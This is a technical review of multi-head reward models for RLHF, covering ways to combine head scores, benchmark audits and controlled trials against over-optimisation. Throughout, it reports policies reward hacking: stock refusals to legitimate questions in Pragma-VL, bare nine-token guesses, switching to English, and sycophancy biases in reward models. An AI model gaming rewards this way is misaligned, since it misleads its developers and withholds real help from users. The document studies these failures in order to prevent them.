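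In the SMORM paper's experiments with 40,000 training pairs, SMORM-F scored 77.4 on HHH-Alignment and GRM scored 75.1. The paper doesn't say which GRM variant the 75.1 represents. The GRM paper reports 78.7 for the SFT variant and 71.6 for full DPO, and 75.1 is close to their average. Compared with GRM's best published variant, SMORM-F was 1.3 points behind on HHH-Alignment, level on MT-Bench and 1.4 points ahead on Unified-Feedback.

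### Accuracy of the rating head

The rating head benefited more from joint training than the preference head did. The table compares the mean predicted rating from SMORM-L with that of a model trained only on ratings. The last column gives the change on Chat-Hard.

| Backbone | Ratings | Rating head alone | SMORM-L | Change on Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | HelpSteer2 | 55.8 | 65.4 | +0.3 |
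| Gemma | UltraFeedback | 50.6 | 63.6 | −1.7 |
| Mistral | HelpSteer2 | 66.0 | 79.9 | +1.7 |
| Mistral | UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 80.7 | −4.1 |

The largest gain was 13.9 points, for Mistral with HelpSteer2. Most of the improvement came from ordinary chat and safety, and both models trained on UltraFeedback got worse on Chat-Hard. SMORM-L did slightly better than SMORM-F with Mistral but much worse with Gemma. With Gemma, SMORM-L scored slightly higher than the ordinary preference model in the HelpSteer2 setting (65.4 against 64.2) but clearly lower in the UltraFeedback setting (63.6 against 68.2).

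Results on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, suggest why the head improved. In its "normal" pairs, the two responses have the same style but differ in an important piece of information. Zhang and colleagues measured how much higher each attribute's predicted rating was for the better response. When the model was trained on ratings alone, the average lead was 0.00 in correctness and 0.08 in helpfulness. With joint training, both were 0.43. In standard deviations, the helpfulness lead rose from 0.09 to 0.55. Complexity should hardly differ within these pairs, and the variance of the differences in its predicted rating fell from 1.29 to 0.11, so it added much less noise to the average. The backbone thus seems to have learned from the preference pairs to separate content from style. But joint training also added 40,000 pairs, so some of the change may come simply from more data.

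In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Zhang and colleagues say that joint training lets a 7-billion-parameter model outperform a 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model scored 89.0 on RewardBench and the larger one 88.8, a negligible difference. Both learned from HelpSteer2 ratings, but the smaller model also had 40,000 preference pairs and an extra network that set a weight for each attribute. With a plain average of the ratings, the same backbone and data gave 79.9, so the result depends heavily on the weighting.

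Zhang and colleagues also used SMORM's rating head to examine how policies changed during out-of-distribution optimisation. When a policy optimised the ordinary reward model's score, the predicted complexity and verbosity of its responses rose, while their predicted helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. When it optimised SMORM-F's score, all five rose. Zhang and colleagues take this as an explanation of why the ordinary model fails.

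The first result is informative because the ordinary model and the rating head are separate networks. The second is close to circular because SMORM-F's preference head shares its features with the rating head used to judge the responses. A response that exploits an error in those features can therefore raise both scores. Theorem 1 also implies that the mean rating will tend to rise with the preference score, whether or not the responses improve.

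The verbosity curves also can't show whether SMORM-F's policy wrote longer answers. HelpSteer2 gives longer responses higher verbosity ratings, but on RM-Bench the jointly trained head gave concise responses higher verbosity scores than the detailed responses they were paired with. Either Zhang and colleagues reversed the scale or the head learned the attribute badly.

### Parallel heads in Pragma-VL

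Another group has compared policies trained against reward models with different arrangements of heads. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, studied models that answer questions about images, where a helpful answer may be unsafe. GPT-4o rated responses for helpfulness and harmlessness from −2 to 2. It also chose how much each should count for the question at hand, which gave every response a weighted score. They then trained three reward models on the same examples, each with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen backbone:

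- The single-head model predicts only the weighted score, using both a Bradley–Terry and a squared-error loss.
- The sequential model first learns to predict helpfulness and harmlessness. Training then freezes everything learned so far, and a small network learns to combine the two predictions into a weighted score.
- The parallel model has heads for helpfulness, harmlessness and the weighted score, and trains them all together on one backbone.

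The parallel design is similar to SMORM, with its weighted head serving as SMORM's preference head. On pairs whose weighted scores differed by at least 2, the parallel model chose the better response in 96.3 ± 0.4% of cases, compared with 85.5 ± 0.7% for the sequential model and 79.1 ± 0.8% for the single-head model.

Wen and colleagues then trained a policy against each reward with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. They sampled 32 responses per prompt and used a KL penalty weight of 0.01. The table gives win rates against the original model on two benchmarks, with GPT-4o as judge. A win rate of 50 means no improvement.

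| Reward model | BeaverTails-V, helpful | BeaverTails-V, harmless | SPA-VL, helpful | SPA-VL, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 13.9 | 29.1 | 8.0 | 29.1 |
| Sequential | 51.4 | 52.6 | 38.4 | 48.3 |
| Parallel | 62.7 | 67.9 | 87.2 | 87.9 |

The policy trained against the single head hacked the reward by learning to give stock refusals to dangerous and legitimate questions alike. The policy trained against the parallel reward did not, but it may have had a different starting point. Its results are identical to those of the full Pragma-VL method, which fine-tunes the model to recognise risky images before reinforcement learning, and Wen and colleagues do not say whether the other two policies had this preparation. Without this fine-tuning, GRPO with the parallel reward gave win rates of 58.5, 65.1, 67.6 and 53.0. These are still higher than those of either alternative, but the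 lead over the sequential design on SPA-VL harmlessness shrinks from about 40 points to 5.

The sequential design also had a disadvantage unrelated to when its heads were trained, because its combining network receives only the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Suppose a response scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness. The weighted score should be 2 if the question is innocent and only helpfulness counts, but −1 if the question is dangerous and only harmlessness counts. The combining network receives the same two numbers in both cases, so it can't get both right. The parallel model's weighted head receives the backbone's features, which can reflect the question, so some of the parallel design's advantage comes from that head's input.

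The comparison with the single head is better evidence for mutual learning, because both final heads read a trainable backbone. But the single head never received the separate helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, so this comparison also can't separate the effect of extra heads from that of extra labels. Wen and colleagues also replaced some rejected responses in the training pairs with reward-hacking outputs from a single-head model. The share replaced is 10% in their main text and 15% in the appendix. They say that all three designs used identical data, but if the single-head model in the comparison was the one that produced these outputs, it could not have trained on them.

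GPT-4o both supplied the training labels and judged the policies, so responses it tends to rate highly would tend to do well at both stages. Wen and colleagues also don't report gold scores during training, so their results show that one reward led to a much better final policy than another, but not how much further a policy could be optimised against the parallel reward before its gold score fell.

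### Independent tests

In *Robometer*, the robot reward model described earlier, replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with the two-video preference head also raised a measure of reward alignment from 0.862 to 0.948. This is consistent with one head's loss changing what the others learn, but both versions used joint training, and the comparison involved no policy optimisation.

No independent group appears to have published an over-optimisation test of SMORM. Wen and colleagues build on its theory but use different data, heads and policy algorithm, so they tested a related design rather than replicating SMORM. The evidence that SMORM limits over-optimisation therefore comes only from its developers, who used one policy model and one gold model and did not report variation between runs.

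## Turning several head scores into one reward

Policy training needs one number for each response, so a model whose heads predict different things needs a rule for combining their scores, and this rule matters as much as the heads. Suppose three heads rate two responses for helpfulness, correctness and verbosity on the HelpSteer2 scale from 0 to 4. Response A gets (3, 3, 1) and response B gets (2, 2, 4), so A is the better answer and is less wordy.

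| Rule | A | B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness head only | 3 | 2 | A |
| Mean | 2.33 | 2.67 | B |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | B |
| Minimum, verbosity rescaled to 0–10 | 2.5 | 2 | A |
| Minimum, verbosity reversed (4 − verbosity) | 3 | 0 | A |

The mean suits heads that estimate the same thing in the same units, because their errors partly cancel. Here, a point of verbosity raises the mean as much as a point of correctness, and verbosity is much easier for a policy to add. The minimum suits requirements that must all hold, since a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. Among heads trained on identical labels, the minimum also penalises disagreement, but these three heads disagree because they measure different things. With these heads, the response with the highest minimum therefore depends on the choice of units and sign.

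Reversing the verbosity score may not be right either. When Wang, Dong and colleagues trained a model to produce responses with chosen attribute levels, asking for a verbosity of 2 worked better than asking for 4. The best verbosity may be in the middle of the scale, and it surely varies with the prompt.

Using a single head, as SMORM-F does, avoids these scale problems. It fails when the head's labels leave out something important, or when the head scores a response too high and another head would have scored it more accurately.

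### Fixed weights

A weighted sum lets a developer leave verbosity out. For policy training, Wang, Dong and colleagues combined their rating heads as

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

If A and B are equally coherent, A now leads by 1.45 points.

An attribute's influence on the reward depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight. In HelpSteer2 the standard deviations are about 1.27 for helpfulness and correctness but 0.65 for coherence. Multiplying each weight by its standard deviation gives 0.83 for helpfulness, 1.02 for correctness and 0.29 for coherence, so coherence has 24% of the total weight but only 14% of the total of these products. Helpfulness and correctness are also almost the same attribute in this dataset, so the weighted sum mostly counts one quality twice.

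Wang, Dong and colleagues chose the weights that best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench prompts, so RewardBench accuracy is not an independent test of this combination. Training a policy with PPO on the combined reward raised its MT-Bench score from 7.96 to 8.13 but lowered its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, from 60.3% to 56.3%. The researchers suspect that accuracy fell because the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses.

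Fixed weights work when each attribute's importance stays about the same across prompts, but not when prompts need different priorities, such as one about explosives and one about algebra.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 rating heads, sets the weight of each head's score separately for each prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built it in four steps, which they describe in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*.

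1. They took the backbone of an existing Bradley–Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and froze it.
2. They fitted a linear layer with 19 outputs to ratings from eight datasets, covering attributes such as honesty, safety and code style. They rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1. Each example had ratings for only a few attributes, and the loss ignored the rest.
3. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from every other score, choosing each multiple so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback.
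4. They trained a small gating network to read the prompt's features and output 19 weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the corrected scores. The gate learned from preference pairs through the Bradley–Terry loss, with everything else frozen.

For example, a refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, and a full answer 0.9 and 0.4. If the gate gives safety a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness 0.2, the refusal gets the higher reward, 0.84 to 0.50. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the full answer gets the higher reward, 0.85 to 0.28. The combining network in Pragma-VL's sequential design couldn't adjust the weighting to the question, because it received the scores but not the question.

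The gate needs a lot of preference data. Wang, Xiong and colleagues used about 585,000 rated examples for the heads and about a million preference pairs, from ten datasets, for the gate. Some of those pairs came from converting the same ratings into preferences, so they aren't all new judgements. Training took little computation because both stages could reuse stored features. They fitted the heads by linear regression on a CPU and trained the gate on a single GPU.

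On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the model that supplied its backbone. These averages include an extra category of older test sets at half weight. Most of the gain was on difficult chat pairs and reasoning. Wang, Xiong and colleagues did not report a version with the same heads and fixed weights, so the gate's share of the gain is unknown. They also did not train a policy against the reward.

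The gate reads only the prompt, so a policy can't change the gate's weights through its response. For any one prompt, though, the weights are fixed, and a weighted sum of linear heads is itself a linear head. The reward therefore depends on a single direction in feature space, as in an ordinary reward model, and the policy can exploit errors along it in the same way. The frozen backbone also rules out mutual learning, so the ratings did not improve the features.

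Like ODIN's length loss, the verbosity correction can leave a bias towards the longer response to each prompt. Gating also depends on identifying the kind of prompt, so an unfamiliar one may get unsuitable weights.

### Whether the heads measure what their names suggest

Weighting a "safety" head heavily on dangerous prompts helps only if the head measures safety. A 2026 audit tested all 19 of ArmoRM's heads separately. To pass, a head had to score the preferred response higher in at least 65% of pairs, with a statistically significant difference in the right direction.

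| Preference data | Pairs | Heads that passed |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 800 | 1 of 19 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 17 of 19 |
| HelpSteer2 (pairs built from ratings) | 799 | 18 of 19 |

The pass mark of 65% is well above chance, so a head can miss it and still be informative. On HH-RLHF, another head reached 61%, which is too far from 50% to be luck with 800 pairs. The complexity and verbosity heads chose the preferred response only 38% and 39% of the time, so HH-RLHF's annotators tended to prefer the response that these heads scored lower. ArmoRM's gate can't use that pattern directly, because its weights are never negative.

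According to the audit, this is because HH-RLHF responses differ in many ways at once, while the other two datasets isolate particular qualities better. Results on targeted pairs from HelpSteer2 support this. When two responses differed mainly in verbosity, the verbosity head picked the more verbose one 95% of the time. But when they differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness head picked the more helpful one only 67% of the time, less often than the heads labelled safety (71%) and engagement (72%).

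HelpSteer2 is the successor to a dataset that supplied ArmoRM's training ratings, so it isn't a fully independent test. The audit also uses head names such as engagement, relevance and depth, which are not among the 19 objectives that Wang, Xiong and colleagues list, so some heads may have the wrong label. Wrong labels would affect the findings about safety and engagement, but not the counts in the table.

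The heads also overlapped heavily. Of the 171 pairs of heads, 25 had a rank correlation above 0.7 in absolute value, and the audit grouped the 19 heads into about five clusters. A plain mean would give more weight to qualities that more heads measured.

### Weights from the entropy of the ratings

In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) set fixed weights without any preference data. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. They then measured the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy predicted which response people preferred less accurately. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on HH-RLHF and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset.

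They therefore set each head's weight in proportion to

e^(−H/τ),

where H is the entropy of the rule's ratings and τ is 2. With five rating levels, a rule that uses them all equally has an entropy of 1.61. A rule that gives one rating 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.33. Their weights would be 0.34 and 0.66. At this τ, no five-level rule can have more than 2.24 times the weight of another, so the method adjusts a plain mean fairly gently.

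On RewardBench's safety tasks, this weighting scored 88.5, against 85.5 for equal weights and 86.0 for a gating network like ArmoRM's. About three quarters of the gain over equal weights came from one task with 136 prompts, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9% (17 more correct prompts). With a different backbone, the gain over equal weights was larger (83.1 against 77.7). Li, Chen and colleagues did not train a policy with the reward.

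The theorem shows that a head which fails to rate better responses higher will get almost no weight when the weights are learned from preferences. This doesn't justify the rule in general, because a head with high entropy can still be accurate. For example, it could spread its ratings evenly from 1 to 5 and still score the better response higher every time.

Entropy is a reasonable guide for weighting safety rules that most responses obey, because widely scattered ratings may mean the rater is unsure. It works poorly when responses really do differ. In HelpSteer2, for example, helpfulness ratings have the widest spread of the five attributes and coherence ratings the narrowest, so a rule that penalises spread would probably give coherence more weight than helpfulness.

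### When one reward varies more than the others

GRPO, the algorithm used for Pragma-VL, adds up the rewards, subtracts the average for the group of responses to the same prompt, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly each response affects the policy. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that a reward with a large spread dominates it. For uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

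σᵢ / √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

where σᵢ is that reward's standard deviation. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost nothing from the first reward.

In a multi-head model, a preference head's scores can vary far more than those of a head that predicts ratings from 0 to 4, so a simple average of the two heads may depend almost entirely on the preference score.

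MO-GRPO standardises each reward within the group before adding them. In the example, both correlations become 0.71. Changing a reward's units or adding a constant to it then has no effect, so the arbitrary level of a preference head's scores on each prompt no longer matters.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, a Llama model learned to answer in English, because the readability reward penalised difficult Japanese words and English text contains none. In a similar test with Chinese, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 14.7% to 68.7% under GRPO but fell to 5.6% under MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for the wrong language reduced the share to 1.2% even under GRPO, so fixing the flawed reward worked at least as well as rebalancing the two rewards.

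Standardising gives every reward a similar influence, which is wrong if one reward matters more or is less reliable, as Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge. It can also amplify noise. If a head gives all the responses in a group nearly the same score, dividing by the scores' tiny standard deviation makes meaningless differences as influential as a real difference in correctness.

### When the combination itself invites exploitation

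Two papers from autumn 2026 show that a policy can exploit a combination even when each reward measures what it should. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse a policy that can pursue either a hard primary goal, such as a correct answer, or an easy auxiliary one, such as a short answer. Suppose the two strategies succeed at these rates:

| Strategy | Correct and short | Correct only | Short only | Neither | Mean reward |
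|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim for a short answer | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0.550 |
| Aim for a correct answer | 10% | 81% | 0% | 9% | 0.505 |

The first strategy gives a correct answer only 10% of the time, compared with 91% for the second, but it earns more reward because it always gets some. Li, Woo and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of GRPO that follows the average update, the policy always ends up with the first strategy, even if it initially favours the second. This holds for any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for satisfying either one.

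Lowering the auxiliary weight to 0.1 would reverse the order in this example, but it wouldn't help on prompts so hard that every response in the group is wrong. The rewards would then be 0 and 0.1, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so a short wrong answer would get the same advantage as with a weight of 1.

They tested several rules by training language models on mathematics problems. One auxiliary reward was for responses under 200 tokens, and the other was for negative final answers, which are correct for only about 5% of the problems. The table gives results for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Pass@4 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts.

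| Rule | Pass@4 with brevity reward | Average length (tokens) | Pass@4 with negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Mean | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
| Trust-anchored gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, most rules produced a policy that wrote a bare guess in nine tokens. The minimum failed too. It rewards only answers that are both correct and short, so a lucky guess was probably the easiest way to get any reward. The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked with the negative-answer reward here, but with a smaller model, every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually produced almost only negative answers.

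The last row is the remedy that Li, Woo and colleagues propose. Trust-anchored gating pays for the auxiliary goal only when the response meets the primary one:

reward = P × (1 + λA) / (1 + λ),

where P and A are 1 for success and 0 for failure. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1. To choose the primary reward, they train a policy briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that moves the policy least, measured by KL divergence per token. In every setting they tried, this picked correctness.

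Applying the formula to learned heads takes care, because these experiments used exact checks with yes-or-no results, while a preference score can be negative. If P is −2, meeting the auxiliary goal lowers the reward from −1 to −2, which penalises the policy for meeting it. A developer would first have to make the primary score non-negative, for instance with a threshold. The gate also gives no protection if the primary head overrates a response, and Li, Woo and colleagues note that a small change in the policy doesn't prove that a reward is trustworthy.

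*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar collapse with rewards for accuracy, format and length. A plain sum gives the same total to a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right one. The policy learns the easy parts first. Correct answers then become rare in each group, leaving little signal for learning accuracy. In one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 within five training steps while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%.

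Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP) keeps changing the weights during training. A reward gets more weight if its average is below the others', if it varies a lot relative to its average, or if it has stopped improving. Suppose each reward is either 0 or 1, accuracy averages 0.2, format and length both average 0.95, and these averages are steady. With the default settings, the weights become about 2.78 for accuracy and 0.11 each for format and length. A wrong answer that meets the format and length goals then earns 0.22, instead of the 2 it would earn if every weight were 1.

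With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with equal weights and 60.7% after training with AMRP. Training with fixed weights that favoured accuracy two to one gave 45.9%.

Yuan and colleagues also tried AMRP with learned heads, using ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The average score rose from 78.9 with equal weights to 79.5 with AMRP for one policy, and from 81.0 to 81.6 for another. The same three heads supplied the training reward and the final scores, so these small gains don't show that the responses improved. The heads were also highly correlated, so AMRP had little imbalance to correct.

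AMRP makes sense when every reward is valid and some are just harder to earn. It is risky when a head is unreliable, because it gives more weight to heads with low and erratic scores. ENCORE would tend to lower the weight of a head with widely scattered scores, so the two methods can adjust the same head's weight in opposite directions. Yuan and colleagues note that adaptive weights do not check the rewards themselves.

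### Several rewards over a longer run

A combination of rewards that works at first may only delay over-optimisation. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained image generators with PPO. When the only reward checked whether the requested objects were present and correctly arranged, the generators soon produced the objects against simplified or missing backgrounds. Adding a reward trained on human preferences restored richer scenes and made the shortcuts milder and later to appear, but they could still dominate with enough training.

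A KL penalty slowed reward growth, but runs with and without it showed similar flaws at similar rewards. The evidence is sample images and the researchers' observations, with no measured rate of reward hacking. The heads in this system belong to the critic, which predicts each reward separately, while the rewards come from separate models. Those models should share fewer errors than heads on one backbone, but Liang and colleagues still recommend stopping training early.

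## Testing a multi-head reward model before and during policy training

To stop training before quality falls, a developer needs a measure of quality other than the reward. They also need one to choose between reward models, because the model with the higher benchmark score does not reliably produce the better policy.

### Benchmark accuracy and policy quality

*RewardBench 2* (2025), the successor to RewardBench, compares the benchmark scores of a group of eight strong reward models, which ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, with the scores of policies trained against them using PPO. The policies scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best one came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. Across the group, the correlation between benchmark score and policy score is about −0.2 for PPO and 0.3 for best-of-n, and with only eight models neither differs reliably from zero. A much weaker reward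 model might well do worse. But a lead of 1.5 points, the most that SMORM had over GRM on the original RewardBench, is almost no evidence about which would train the better policy.

A reward model's benchmark accuracy can better predict the trained policy's results when the benchmark is closer to the policy's task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes policies trained with GRPO against 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variance in the policies' results, while accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its benchmark of individual users' preferences predicts best-of-n and PPO results better than general benchmarks.

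Accuracy also counts a choice as correct even when it was made for a bad reason, such as picking the better response because it is longer. *R-Align* (2026) examines this in language models that explain their verdicts. The share of correct verdicts was only weakly related to how well the trained policies performed. A score that also took the explanations into account correlated at 0.947 with policy performance on one dataset, HelpSteer3. A numerical head gives no explanation, so the developer has to test for bad reasons by changing one property of a response at a time.

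### Biases to test for first

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports such tests on five reward models. Four were at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa.

| Bias | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Make a correct answer to a maths problem nearly three times as long, and compare each version with a wrong answer | The older model favoured long answers; several newer ones penalised them |
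| Overconfidence | Add "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average |
| Sycophancy | Have the user suggest a wrong answer to a question that the model otherwise judges correctly | The models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases |
| Style | Correlate reward with how typical a response is of a particular language model | 0.08 to 0.12 on average, but 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models |
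| Answer order | Move the correct answer to a different position | Gaps of 2% to 28% |

The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, but some of those models chose short wrong answers over long correct ones. Tests of a length head like ODIN's should therefore check for bias towards short answers as well as long ones.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove each bias by finding its direction in the features and subtracting it. This reduced the length, overconfidence and order biases with little loss of benchmark accuracy. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers to each maths problem, the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

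Sycophancy was harder to remove, because reducing agreement with users' wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with their correct ones. Extra linear heads would not help if the backbone represents agreement and correctness along the same direction. The study did not include policy training, so it does not show how strongly a policy would exploit any of these biases.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, which tests a wider range of flaws. It has 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a similar one that contains a particular flaw. Eight of the 13 types of flaw concern law, policy and compliance, such as invented court cases, a missing part of a legal test, or the removal of words like "likely". The other five come from an existing test and include fluent answers to a slightly different question from the one asked.

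Eight reward models chose the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of test pairs, and every model scored below 70% on at least one pattern of flaw. For example, a 3-billion-parameter GRM averaged 74.2%. It chose correctly in all 70 pairs where the flawed response reversed the burden of proof, but in only 15 of the 70 where the flawed response stated uncertain conclusions as certain. Length can't explain this, because the two responses in these pairs were almost equally long. Style might explain part of it, since GPT-5-mini produced the flawed responses by rewriting the good ones.

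HARVE is the repair that Liu and colleagues propose. It changes only the head's weights:

1. Take about 20 training pairs for each of the model's three or four worst patterns, and keep those where the model prefers the flawed response.
2. For each pattern, average the difference in features between the flawed and good responses. This gives one direction per pattern.
3. Replace the head's weights w with w − αPw, where Pw is the part of w that lies in the space spanned by these directions.

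The paper's text gives an average gain of 21.1 points on the targeted patterns, but the average calculated from its results table is 24.0. In the same table, accuracy on the other patterns fell slightly for three of the eight models.

HARVE's effect on a policy is unknown, because Liu and colleagues did not use the edited models in RLHF or best-of-n. They chose values of α between 1.10 and 2.50, and any value above 1 reverses the head's preference along the removed directions. A policy could then earn reward by moving the opposite way, for instance by adding needless caveats. The edit can be applied to every linear head in a multi-head model, but only policy training would show whether a policy exploits the reversal.

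### A trial that isolates the effect of the heads

Suppose a developer has preference pairs and rated responses, and wants to know whether a joint model like SMORM limits over-optimisation. Comparing it with an ordinary reward model isn't enough, because the joint model has more labels. Four controls separate the possible explanations:

| Control | Difference from the joint model | Conclusion if it does equally well |
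|---|---|---|
| Preference head only | No ratings | The ratings and the second head added nothing |
| One head, same data | Ratings converted into extra preference pairs | The extra labels helped, but the second head did not |
| Two separate models | No shared backbone | Sharing saves computation without improving the reward |
| Joint model, shuffled ratings | Ratings attached to the wrong responses | What the ratings said about each response did not matter |

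Converting ratings into pairs discards ties and the absolute level of each rating, so a narrow win over the one-head control could be due to the information the control lost. In the shuffled control, all the ratings of one response should move together to preserve the correlations between attributes. Shuffled labels can do harm, as they did in the image-editing study, so the joint model must also beat the preference head alone.

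All the models should get the same training compute and the same number of hyperparameter trials. If the two separate models together use as much compute for scoring as the joint model, each would be about half its size. The same judge should supply both the preferences and the ratings, since otherwise the ratings might help only because they came from a better judge.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) give figures that help plan the rest of the trial. They trained 1-billion-parameter policies to summarise Reddit posts, using Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Each of three seeds had its own starting policy, preference data and reward model. The final win rate against human-written summaries was 21.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points across seeds.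 With that much variation, two methods with three seeds each must differ by about 12 points before they can be distinguished at the usual 95% level. Ten seeds each would lower this to about 5 points. Using the same starting policies and data for every reward model would reduce the noise further.

The same experiment shows why the developer should continue training past the baseline's peak and save checkpoints. The baseline policies ended training with a win rate of 21.0%, but had reached 55.8% earlier. With the remedy that Ono and colleagues propose, the final win rate was 60.0% and the best was 62.1%. The remedy therefore improves the win rate by 39 points for a developer who can't detect the peak and trains to the end, but by only about 6 points for one who can stop at the best checkpoint. To avoid favouring lucky checkpoints, the developer should choose the best checkpoint on one set of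 prompts and measure its win rate on another.

Win rates also depend on the judge. On the same checkpoints, the final win rates of the remedy and the baseline were 60.0% and 21.0% with the gold model as judge, 78.5% and 28.6% with GPT-4.1 Nano, and 43.7% and 13.3% with Gemma 3. The ranking of the two methods is more trustworthy than any one of these win rates. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate on the evaluation prompts, which favours methods with more settings to tune. A new trial should tune on separate prompts and use a second judge that labelled none of the training data.

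People should then compare responses from the joint model's policy with those from each control's policy, without knowing which is which. They should do this for both the best and the last checkpoints. For a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 comparisons and 2.5 with 400.

The joint model limits over-optimisation if the policy trained on it reaches a higher peak gold score than every control and its score falls less afterwards, and if the human judges agree with that ranking. If the policy's gold score is higher but starts to fall at the same KL divergence, the reward is more accurate but no harder to exploit. If the score peaks later but at the same height, the developer has more time to stop training, but the best policy is no better. The case for multiple heads fails if one head trained on the same data does as well, or if the gold model scores the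 joint model's policy higher but people do not prefer it.

### Warning signs without a gold score

Ordinary training has no gold score to plot, but a developer can still collect a few hundred human comparisons at regular intervals. Each comparison is between a response from the current policy and one from an earlier checkpoint, both to the same new prompt. If the reward keeps rising while the win rate stays near 50%, the responses are no longer improving. With 200 comparisons, the win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so several checks in a row are more reliable than one.

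Developers can test the reward model itself by checking its ranking of two responses from the current policy against a human's choice. In Ono and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the ordinary reward model's accuracy on such pairs fell towards 50%, the level expected from guessing, as the policy moved away from its starting point. Checking each head's ranking in the same way also shows which head has become unreliable.

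Answer length takes less work to monitor. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model against an ordinary reward model. Its answers became 36% longer, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.8% to 25.6%. The length-adjusted win rate rose less, from 15.5% to 22.7%, and its MT-Bench score fell from 6.4 to 6.3. Longer answers can be better, so it is useful to check whether people still prefer the new policy when both responses are about the same length.

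A program can also easily measure repetition by counting how many responses share an opening line, or how much of each response repeats earlier phrases. The story-writing policy that began 94% of its outputs with the same line would have failed the first check despite its high gold score. Testers can also count how often the policy shows biases found before training, such as accepting a user's false claim or omitting a caveat.

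The developer can compare heads by expressing each score in standard deviations from its average on the starting policy's responses. If the preference score has risen by 2.0, verbosity by 1.5 and correctness by 0.1, the policy is probably padding its answers. Heads that measure different things can diverge even when nothing is wrong, so a divergence is a reason to read the responses where they differ most.

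Agreement between heads is much weaker evidence than divergence, because the heads share features and often labels. Suppose 30% of checkpoints are over-optimised, and the heads' scores rise together in 95% of sound checkpoints and 80% of over-optimised ones. A joint rise then lowers the probability of over-optimisation only from 30% to 27%, while divergence raises it to 63%.

Even an ensemble of separate reward models can fail to detect over-optimisation. Ono and colleagues tested an ensemble of three, with a penalty when they disagreed. On the summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the ensemble had a win rate of 6.1%, compared with 21.0% for a single reward model, and using larger reward models in the ensemble did not help. On AlpacaFarm with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the ensemble did better than the single model (38.3% against 26.9%).

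### Remedies that act elsewhere

Four recent methods address over-optimisation without relying on extra prediction heads. They change the weighting of the reward model's training data, the model's inputs, its output layer or the policy update.

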